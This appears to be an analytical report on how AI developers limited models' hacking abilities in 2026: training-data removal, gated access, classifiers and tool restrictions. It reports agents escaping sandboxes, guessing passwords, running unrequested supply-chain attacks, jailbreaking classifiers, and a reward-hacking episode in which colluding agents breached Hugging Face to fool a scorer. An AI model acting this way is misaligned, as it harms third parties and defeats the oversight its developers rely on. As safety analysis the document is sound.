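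In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, says it thinks K3 trails the best closed models less in basic knowledge of cybersecurity than in reliability, meaning the ability to keep a long operation coherent, recover from setbacks and turn partial progress into a finished result. A developer can improve these general skills without showing the model any hacking material, and Moonshot went on to make K3.1 Pro through more training on long tasks.

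### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with far more computation spent on later training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects at once. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes the cyber measures more fully. As the training grew, Moonshot found that the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack.

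Moonshot traced the skill to two sources. One was security-related text in the general data for *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which a model trains further on selected material. The other was some security tasks among the reinforcement-learning environments. The company removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

In the Deep Ignorance experiment, O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning of pretraining, whereas Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, which had already learned whatever its own training taught it about security. Moonshot's measure therefore withholds further practice but does not remove what the model knew in July. Rathi and Radford's result on late filtering suggests that removing material after most of the learning has happened does much less than filtering from the start.

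Unlike Anthropic, Moonshot compared versions trained with and without the measure. Its own test covers recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution with the usual defences switched on. The version that kept the security data solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0 percent. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that K3 had solved 33.3 percent and that Moonshot measured a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, at 85.7 percent. All these figures are Moonshot's own, and no outsider has confirmed them.

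The test also looks very small, probably 21 tasks. A score of 81.0 percent is 17 out of 21, and 90.5 percent is 19 out of 21. The scores for K3, V4.1-Flash and another open model, GLM-5.3, which got 57.1 percent, come to 7, 18 and 12 out of 21. All five scores are unlikely to fit by accident. If the test does have 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer tasks without the security data, and two equally skilled models could easily differ by that much through luck.

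The version trained with the security data solved 12 more tasks than K3, and the released version solved 10 more. If that difference is real, leaving out the security data prevented about a sixth of the improvement, and the rest of the training produced the other five sixths. Moonshot may have failed to remove some security material, in which case general training contributed somewhat less. But the pattern is the same as at Anthropic, which is a different company and used different methods.

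### Testing since the weights came out

Moonshot published the weights in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), so anyone with enough hardware can now check the company's claims. The outside results so far concern general ability. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model above the leading open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. There seems to be no independent test of its hacking skill yet. Repeating the joint British and American evaluation would be most useful, because the results could be compared directly with K3's.

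One of the general results bears on hacking. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that Arena, a company that ranks models from real users' sessions, placed K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models in its ranking of agents. K3.1 Pro improved most over K3 in running commands on a computer without errors. K3 was 4.5 percent below the average model on this measure, and K3.1 Pro was 7.9 percent above it. Irregular found that K3 fell short on this sort of reliability, so there is reason to expect that K3.1 Pro would get further than step 17 on the simulated network, regardless of what Moonshot removed.

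The same Chinese report lists Moonshot's scores on two public tests. On ExploitBench, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 percent, against 83 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 91 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100 for GPT-6 Astra. On ExploitGym, where agents must turn 869 known vulnerabilities into working exploits, it scored 20.7 percent, and those three models scored between 30 and 42. K3.1 Pro was well ahead of GLM-5.3 on both tests. K3 had scored 32 percent on ExploitBench in July. K3 and K3.1 Pro had different testers, so their scores may not be strictly comparable, but the difference in method would have to be very large to produce a rise of that size.

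Moonshot's stated aim was the modest one of avoiding open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in the Indian Express. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, but by its own figures the gap may be small. Anthropic had reported a score of 70 percent on ExploitBench for Opus 5, which was three months old by then, and Mythos 5 scored 78 percent. The two companies may have run and scored the test differently, but K3.1 Pro looks roughly level with the best closed models of the summer.

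A bigger problem with the comparison is that a criminal can't freely use a closed model's full hacking ability, because its developer blocks exploit requests and can close the account. Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro gets all of its ability with no supervision. For misuse, the relevant comparison is with other models an attacker could already download. That comparison gives Moonshot a better argument than the one it made, since its own test puts DeepSeek's open model slightly ahead of K3.1 Pro. But that is a single small test, and Moonshot's figures for ExploitBench and ExploitGym do not include DeepSeek.

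### Hy4 and China's draft export controls

Other Chinese developers have taken similar steps. In November the reporters Ding and Anderson wrote that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model. Z.AI reviewed the security risks of GLM-5.3 and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the model's weights in August.

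Hy4 is much weaker evidence than K3.1 Pro, because there are no comparable scores with and without Tencent's measures. Hy4 does seem to have kept its general ability, though. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that it came first in a blind test judged by 213 finance professionals.

Chinese law may soon give developers another reason to make such cuts. In October the Ministry of Commerce published draft export controls for public comment that would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict AI tools that help people discover vulnerabilities. The draft refers to attacks on critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. Ding and Anderson add that it could limit the overseas use of language models that the government considers "world-leading".

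They present the reduced models as a response to the draft. That may be true of Tencent, but it is less convincing for Moonshot. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro only about a week after the draft appeared and must have decided what to leave out of its training well before then, though it may have expected the rules. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, thinks Beijing increasingly sees these capabilities as strategic assets, which would give it a reason to restrict exports apart from safety.

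A government can use export controls to stop a company from publishing a model's weights, but once the weights are online, it can't control who gets them. The controls would therefore have to work before release, and officials would need a test for how much hacking skill is too much. Such a test would be hard to design because, according to Moonshot's figures, a model can have reduced cyber capabilities and still solve four fifths of a set of exploit tasks.

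### What a lower score denies a user with the weights

Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro may retrain it. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model's licence allows people to modify, fine-tune and redistribute it, and criminals would ignore a licence that forbade this. The missing material is also easy to replace, because reports of old vulnerabilities and their patches are public.

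Size is a more serious obstacle. The weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, so an ordinary computer can't run the model, let alone retrain it. Maiwald and colleagues could cheaply undo the filtering of their protein models, but K3.1 Pro has more than 900 times as many parameters as the largest of those. Retraining it would take a well-funded group, but once one such group published the retrained weights, everybody else could use them.

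Most attackers would have little reason to bother. Moonshot counts a task as solved if the model succeeds in any of three attempts. If every attempt had the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others, the score would be

$$1-(1-p)^3.$$

A score of 81.0 percent then means $p\approx 0.42$, and 90.5 percent means $p\approx 0.54$. On average, an attacker would need about 2.4 attempts with the released model and 1.8 with the version that kept the security data. This is only a rough guide because real tasks vary in difficulty, but it suggests that an attacker can make up for most of what Moonshot removed by running the model a little longer, which costs far less than retraining it.

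The measure probably does more against people with little skill, who will use the model unmodified and give up when it fails. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving out offensive material is a good balance between cost and effectiveness, "but it's not perfect". The cost was indeed low, but the effectiveness is doubtful as long as the best evidence for it is a difference of two tasks.

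Hackers have used DeepSeek's open model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to the security company CrowdStrike, cited by Ding and Anderson. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the UK institute's estimate that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, and its warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". If general training supplies most of the hacking skill, removing security data from an open model's training accounts for perhaps a few weeks of that delay.

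Opus 5 is different because its users don't have the weights. Nobody outside Anthropic can give it the missing practice in building exploits, so the gap lasts as long as customers use that model. The withheld training backs up the classifiers. If a user gets a forbidden request past them, Opus 5 is less likely to finish the exploit than Mythos 5 would be.

### What it denies an agent that can still program

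New exploits are of limited use to a misaligned agent because it is usually already inside a company's systems, with some permissions and often with passwords. Its easiest way to get more access is to look for a mistake that somebody has made, and Opus 5 did as well as Mythos 5 on networks full of such mistakes.

In its own use of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model on rare occasions tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish what a user had asked for. In one case an early version was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored. It found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own, and it does not think these actions pose a significant risk. But guessing common passwords takes no hacking skill, so cutting training data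 would not have removed the model's ability to do it.

In a more serious incident in August, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment at the UK institute and looked up a benchmark's answers online. It had scored 0 out of 41 for full exploits on ExploitBench, and an evaluator who inferred from that score that K3 could not escape would have been wrong.

Leaving out exploit training helps more when the company has already closed the easy escape routes. In a well-configured environment with no stray passwords or forgotten network connections, an agent can get out only by exploiting a flaw in the software that confines it, and this is the skill in which Opus 5 is weaker. On ExploitBench it achieved arbitrary code execution in 99 of 410 attempts, compared with 132 for Mythos 5. That is an improvement, but a barrier that fails in about a quarter of attempts is not reliable. The models in the test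 also knew which vulnerability to use, whereas an agent would have to find one first, but Opus 5 is good at finding them.

An agent can also keep trying. Anthropic ran half of the ExploitBench attempts with an automatic prompt that told the model to continue whenever it stopped early. With this prompt, Opus 5 reached an average of 10.14 of 16 milestones, compared with 9.62 without it, while Mythos 5 averaged 10.80 with the same prompting. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that Opus 5 doesn't trail Mythos 5 simply because it gives up too soon.

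For an open-weight model, the same reasoning holds only while the operator uses the weights as Moonshot published them. A company that fine-tunes K3.1 Pro on its own security work, for good reasons, may restore its hacking skills and then use the model in an agent with access to the company's systems.

### What defenders lose

Withholding exploit training can produce a model that finds flaws as well as Mythos 5 but turns far fewer of them into exploits. Such a model helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker needs a working exploit, while a defender can often repair a flaw as soon as someone points it out. If Anthropic could keep that gap between finding and exploiting flaws as its models improve, that would be better than a model that knows nothing about security.

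Defenders still lose something when a model lacks hacking skills. A large software project may have thousands of reported bugs, and a working exploit is the most convincing proof that a bug is dangerous and needs fixing first. People who test a company's defences by attacking them also need exploits. Anthropic lets vetted security professionals use Opus 5 with fewer blocks, but removing blocks doesn't give the model skills it never practised, so these customers would need a stronger model.

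Anthropic also lets every customer use Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but still blocks the same work on compiled programs. It reasons that defenders usually have the source code of their own software and attackers usually don't. That is true of most commercial products but not of open-source software, which attackers can read too, and the OSS-Fuzz test on which Opus 5 did so well consists entirely of open-source projects. An attacker could use the model to find a flaw in one of them and build the exploit some other way. Anthropic presumably judged that the benefit to programmers, who can now check their own code, outweighs this risk.

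Moonshot was less selective in what it removed. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the removed tasks included vulnerability research, which defenders depend on. Moonshot also argues that open models improve security by helping organisations inspect old software that rarely gets attention, but removing practice in finding flaws should make a model worse at this. Moonshot's published comparison covers only building exploits, so it does not show whether the model lost more of the skill that attackers need or the skill that defenders need.

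Removing the security data doesn't seem to have hurt K3.1 Pro's coding ability. Moonshot reports a score of 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to Opus 5.5's 66.4 percent. Comparing K3.1 Pro with the version that kept the security data would be a better check.

The effect on oversight is probably small in both cases. A model that watches other agents for break-ins has to recognise suspicious commands and weak points in code, and Opus 5 remains good at finding weak points. It might be worse at judging whether a half-finished exploit would work, and so at deciding how urgently to call a human. A company with a stronger in-house model can use that for monitoring. A small firm that runs K3.1 Pro on its own machines may have only that model for both its agents and their monitor.

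## One model with two levels of access: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Withholding exploit training left Claude Opus 5 weaker at hacking for every customer, including security teams who could have used the skill. Six weeks earlier, in June 2026, Anthropic had instead left the hacking skill in the weights of a stronger model and decided customer by customer who could use it.

Anthropic released this model on 9 June under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which has safety classifiers that route requests on certain subjects to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without the cyber safeguards, and only vetted organisations could use it. Most of them already belonged to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic had been giving an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to cyber defenders and companies responsible for critical software. Giving vetted users capabilities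 that the general public cannot have is called *gated access*.

### How Fable 5 reroutes a request

Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 check both user requests and the model's output for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which here means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. When a classifier detects one of these, it stops Fable 5 from responding, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The distillation classifier protects the limits on access, because a rival that copied Fable 5's abilities could release them without safeguards.

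In cybersecurity, the classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the *safety margin*. Many jailbreaks move the line between blocked and allowed requests only a little, so if the margin is wide, an attacker who finds one of these still gets nothing dangerous. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than in any earlier launch.

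The wide margin makes false alarms common. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Suppose they triggered in exactly 5 percent, that one session in a thousand was malicious, and that the classifiers caught every malicious one. The malicious share of flagged sessions would be

$$\frac{0.001}{0.05}=0.02,$$

so 49 of every 50 flagged users would have done nothing wrong. The one in a thousand is only a guess, but any plausible figure gives a similar picture.

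Fable 5 hands over most biology and chemistry requests, whereas earlier Anthropic models blocked only a narrow set related to weapons. One reason Anthropic gives is an experiment in which it asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Such predictions are used in designing gene therapies, but they could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein language models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The company also planned to vary access by subject as well as by customer, through a separate programme that would give biomedical researchers Fable 5 without the biology safeguards but with the cyber ones.

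The fallback model's abilities set the limit for an ordinary malicious user. Anthropic's system card reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, because the classifiers keep rerouting the work to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Opus 4.8 produced only about a tenth as many working exploits as Mythos 5, so the rerouting removes most of what a malicious user would gain from the stronger model.

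These results assume that the user doesn't try to evade the classifiers. Anthropic also paid outsiders to try, and in over 1,000 hours they found no *universal* jailbreak, meaning a single method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief testing window. In February, the institute had published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic concedes that it probably can't prevent all universal jailbreaks and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch. To help catch them, it keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days so it can look for attacks spread over many requests.

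### Why Anthropic suspended both models

Three days after the launch, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government applied export controls to both models on 12 June, which required the company to keep them from foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5.

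The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. By Anthropic's account, the cause was this bypass by outside researchers, not anything the model did on its own. The government's account is less detailed. InfoQ (2026) quotes David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, who hoped that Anthropic "remediates the safety issue" so that the model could return to general release.

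Anthropic disputes how serious the issue was. It gave the same material to weaker models, and several of them, including Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results hold, Amazon's method reached only into the safety margin and gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but the comparison is the right one, because a bypass matters only to the extent that it gives people more than they can get elsewhere. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

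Although Anthropic said the Amazon technique was hardly dangerous, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. Partly to avoid a repeat, it began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale scores how far a jailbreak takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to use and how easily someone could find it. The Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion.

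The suspension also shows how little a company knows about its public customers. Anthropic couldn't establish even their nationality. Gated access requires knowing who the users are, which is feasible for a few dozen organisations that apply and wait for approval but much harder for everyone who opens an account.

### OpenAI's version: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced the same problem in September with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level. The rating means that, given the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version will review code for security flaws and patch them but refuses to write proof-of-concept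 exploits. A small group of testers got access for advanced security work first, and other defenders are due to follow through OpenAI's Daybreak programme.

Fable 5 passes flagged requests to another model, while OpenAI relies more on training Astra itself to refuse. When OpenAI tested jailbreaks seeking forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers catch some of what Astra fails to refuse, and OpenAI makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

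Figures from August, for the generation before Astra, show how much difference the refusals make on their own. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes two tiers of Daybreak. Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level cyber guardrails, and Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separate model for advanced vulnerability research. The Next Web reports how often the model in each tier completed a set of advanced requests, such as developing exploit chains or bypassing a login, on an internal OpenAI measure.

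| Access | Share of advanced cyber requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer guardrails changed almost nothing, so Sol's trained refusals were enough to block nearly all of these requests. Blue may still help with less extreme work, which this measure doesn't cover. To allow the advanced work, OpenAI had to supply a model it had trained for that purpose.

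That is fine if the only worry is who uses the model. If the worry is the model's own behaviour, training it to stop refusing exploit work may also weaken whatever restraint it has when nobody has asked for an exploit. OpenAI seems to have had this in mind by November, when it released GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes it as an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research in scope.

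### Screening an agent's own steps

Exploit code looks much the same whether a user asked for it or an agent decided to write it. Suppose a Fable 5 agent is repairing a company's billing software, finds that it lacks permission to change a file, and starts writing an exploit to get around the restriction. A classifier that reads the output can flag the exploit and pass the work to Opus 4.8, which is much less likely to finish it. Unlike a refusal, this safeguard doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

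This is an inference from how the classifiers work. The launch tests Anthropic describes start from a harmful request, so they don't measure how often the classifiers catch a dangerous step the agent came up with itself. OpenAI made this a separate requirement for Astra, whose safeguards have to cover both malicious users and a model that causes cyber harm with no malicious user involved. To catch harm from the model itself, OpenAI runs additional classifiers over its reasoning and actions, and these can stop a task automatically. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may then have to review the action before the work continues. Through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, the task ends.

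Stopping a misbehaving agent is probably better than rerouting its request to another model. Anthropic also notifies the user, but the fallback model answers the flagged step as though it were an ordinary request, and the agent's work may continue without anyone having looked at it. OpenAI's monitor has a weakness too, because Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor under some adversarial conditions, according to Campus Technology.

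Both kinds of screen can also miss an agent that does harm without hacking. Before releasing Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to contain the agent. Solving most of the tasks required escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Fable 5 shares its weights with Mythos 5 and presumably has the same tendency. Logging in with a password that someone left exposed involves no exploit, so a classifier trained to recognise cyberattacks could easily mistake it for routine work.

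Mythos 5.2 is a large improvement, but it more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than earlier Claude models did. Anthropic admits that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### What lifting the screen leaves in place

Vetting can establish that an applicant works for a real security company and has a good reason to want exploits, so it is a sensible way to keep Mythos 5 from criminals. But vetting the customer doesn't establish anything about the model, and when Anthropic lifts the cyber safeguards for a trusted organisation, it also removes the check on dangerous steps taken by the organisation's agents.

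A hospital's security team might get approval to test the hospital's defences with Mythos 5. Even if the team is honest, its agent has full hacking skills, no cyber classifier, and the access to the hospital's network that the job requires. Gated access tends to put the least restricted agents into the most sensitive systems, because the organisations that run those systems have the strongest case for approval.

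Anthropic's automated alignment tests found little misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, about as much as in Opus 4.8. That is some reassurance, but AISI, a trusted tester, has already had trouble with the model. Its *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation, and the institute later published a study of why Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack.

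Astra behaved similarly in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in the UK institute's test, Astra, with its cyber classifiers switched off, completed unrequested supply-chain attacks in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such attacks plant harmful code in software that other people install.

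OpenAI's tests had suggested the opposite. One of them, based on an earlier incident, placed tempting targets near a very hard task. Sol went for the targets in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Both results can be true, because a model can learn to avoid one kind of misconduct and still commit another. Together they suggest that passing a test modelled on an earlier failure is weak evidence that a model is safe to run without classifiers. Models may also behave differently once they notice that a test is a simulation, which the UK institute calls the main limitation of its own result.

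Later tests show how much ability the public safeguards hold back. The UK institute built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route in, then gave the models a single goal, to take administrative control of the research division's systems. With safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, and Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, some of its protections were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended, so a well-guarded company would be harder to break into. Even so, a vetted customer gets an agent with this ability once a developer removes both the refusals and the classifiers.

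A developer could lift only part of the screen for vetted users, who need to ask for exploits but don't need an agent that attacks targets they never named. Authorised and unauthorised attacks may look almost identical as text, so a classifier that reads only the text would struggle to tell them apart. A monitor that also has the customer's list of permitted targets could check each action against it. This would protect against a misbehaving agent without blocking the customer's own work, though it depends on the customer drawing up an accurate list.

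### What the screen costs defenders

The 5 percent figure is an average, and some users are blocked more often than others. A novelist may never trigger a classifier, while a security engineer might trigger one repeatedly. Axios reported in August that the leading models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called Fable 5's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" at launch, as quoted by Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published in October, acknowledges that the company's public models "block most cyber work".

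Rerouting softens this, because a defender whose request is flagged still gets an answer from a capable model. But that model is the weaker one, and the difference is greatest on difficult security work. OpenAI expected Astra's checks to interrupt legitimate work too, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to security.

Anthropic loosened the classifiers with Opus 5 in July, letting every customer search source code for vulnerabilities. Fable 5's classifiers had treated such requests as ambiguous and blocked them. The company could probably accept the risk because Opus 5, which had no hacking practice, is worse at turning a flaw into an exploit. A developer that withholds a skill from a model can screen requests less strictly, which is perhaps the best practical argument for combining the two measures.

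Since then Anthropic has begun blocking fewer requests, while OpenAI has tightened its limits. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cyber blocks down by about 60 percent and biology blocks by about 40 percent. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, which also makes false alarms less disruptive. OpenAI tightened its default limits for GPT-6.2 in the same month because the new Astra achieved arbitrary code execution in 53.5 percent of attempts on recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

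The public version of GPT-6.2 has the same weights as the version OpenAI had reserved for vetted security teams two weeks earlier, but it refuses most of the dangerous work. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* therefore overstates what a buyer can get when it argues that the restricted model is now on open sale and that banks must assume attackers have it. There is still some reason for concern, because in early tests the new models resisted attempts to get round their rules less well than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI adjusted the refusals afterwards.

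Vetting programmes are the other way to spare defenders. Anthropic's now has three tiers, so a team can apply for only as much access as its work needs. Claude Enterprise customers outside the programme can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they have been fixed. Anthropic limits what the model can be used for in this product, so it doesn't have to vet each user. That approach seems promising for misaligned agents too, because an agent that can only scan code and report on it has fewer ways to do harm than an unrestricted one.

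### Researchers outside the gate

Fable 5 launched with one restriction that users could not see. For a narrow set of requests about developing frontier AI models, Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by altering the prompt or steering the model's internal signals. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, thezvi calls this a serious mistake and reports that Anthropic withdrew it within 48 hours after a strongly negative reaction. After that, Anthropic visibly routed flagged requests to Opus 4.8.

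Hidden limits are particularly bad for safety research. A researcher who gets a poor result from a model needs to know whether the model lacks the ability or a safeguard interfered, and a secret intervention makes that impossible. With a visible fallback, the researcher at least knows which model answered.

Gated access also lets the developer choose who may examine the unrestricted version. In September, Anthropic reportedly left the UK AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing for the first time, when it tested Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The institute was again one of the outside testers for Mythos 5.2.

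## Limiting tools and network access: the agent test incidents of 2026

Developers can limit an agent's access to networks, files, credentials and programs, so that a dangerous step fails even if the safety classifiers that check what the agent writes miss it. This is called *tool restriction*. Unlike gated access, which limits who may use a model, it limits what the model can reach while in use.

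Suppose a company has an agent that checks suppliers' invoices against its accounts. The company can run the agent in a sandbox, so that anything it damages is a disposable copy. It can allow connections only to a short list of sites, such as the suppliers' own portals. It can issue a narrow credential, meaning a password or key that opens only the invoice folder. It can make the accounts read-only, so the agent can report a wrong figure but not change it. And it can require a person's approval before any payment goes out. The agent can still do its job under these limits, but it can do little else.

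### Limits outside the model and limits in the prompt

Ordinary software enforces most of these limits without needing the model's cooperation. A firewall that permits five sites will refuse a connection to a sixth, whether the agent is looking for a manual or trying to send out a copy of its own weights. The company therefore doesn't have to know the agent's goals, but a skilled agent may still find a flaw in the firewall. Human approval depends more on the agent's honesty, because an agent may be able to mislead the person who approves its actions.

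A limit that exists only in the prompt depends on the model to understand it, apply it to situations the prompt doesn't cover, and keep obeying it for hours. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking test in which the agents had live internet access. The prompt listed the networks that were in scope and named several systems that were not. The institute later identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI says two of them involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's model.

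Instructions still help. After its own incident that month, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the prompt and software that customers get, which encourage it to stay within bounds. These experiments were preliminary, however. Developers also run such tests thousands of times, and if 700 agents would otherwise have misbehaved, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven that did.

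### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring the hacking skill of several models on ExploitGym, a test of exploit building. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model, never meant for release, that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The company switched off its cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities, so it relied on isolation to contain them.

According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent had its own closed workspace with a command line and programming tools, and no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI didn't intend the agents to be able to contact one another either. Because agents often need to install software packages, the company made one deliberate exception and let them reach an internal server that held copies of public packages.

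Agents discovered they could leave notes for one another on the package server, then found previously unknown flaws in its software that let them reach the internet through it. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect directly, but the agent then got online by exploiting the server. Once online, the agents collected credentials that people had accidentally left in public. They used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break into the company, which hosts open models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

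Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Agents had been leaving each other notes on the server since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test run didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the server. The responders took it offline, and OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI didn't link them to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

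OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and that about 1,200 of them discovered the improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

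### What the agents were after

OpenAI and METR agree that the agents were trying to get a passing score. OpenAI calls this *reward hacking*, which means finding a way to earn a reward without doing the task as its designers intended. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the solutions online.

According to METR, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret code that proves success on any task. They believed, wrongly as far as METR knows, that the scoring program would also read the record of their work and reject a code obtained improperly. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Stealing the answers seems to have been a secondary aim.

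METR's account fits the details better, because the agents could already produce the answers. But its evidence is limited, because the investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. On either account, the agents had a narrow aim unrelated to Hugging Face itself. They were still misaligned in the sense that matters here, since many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

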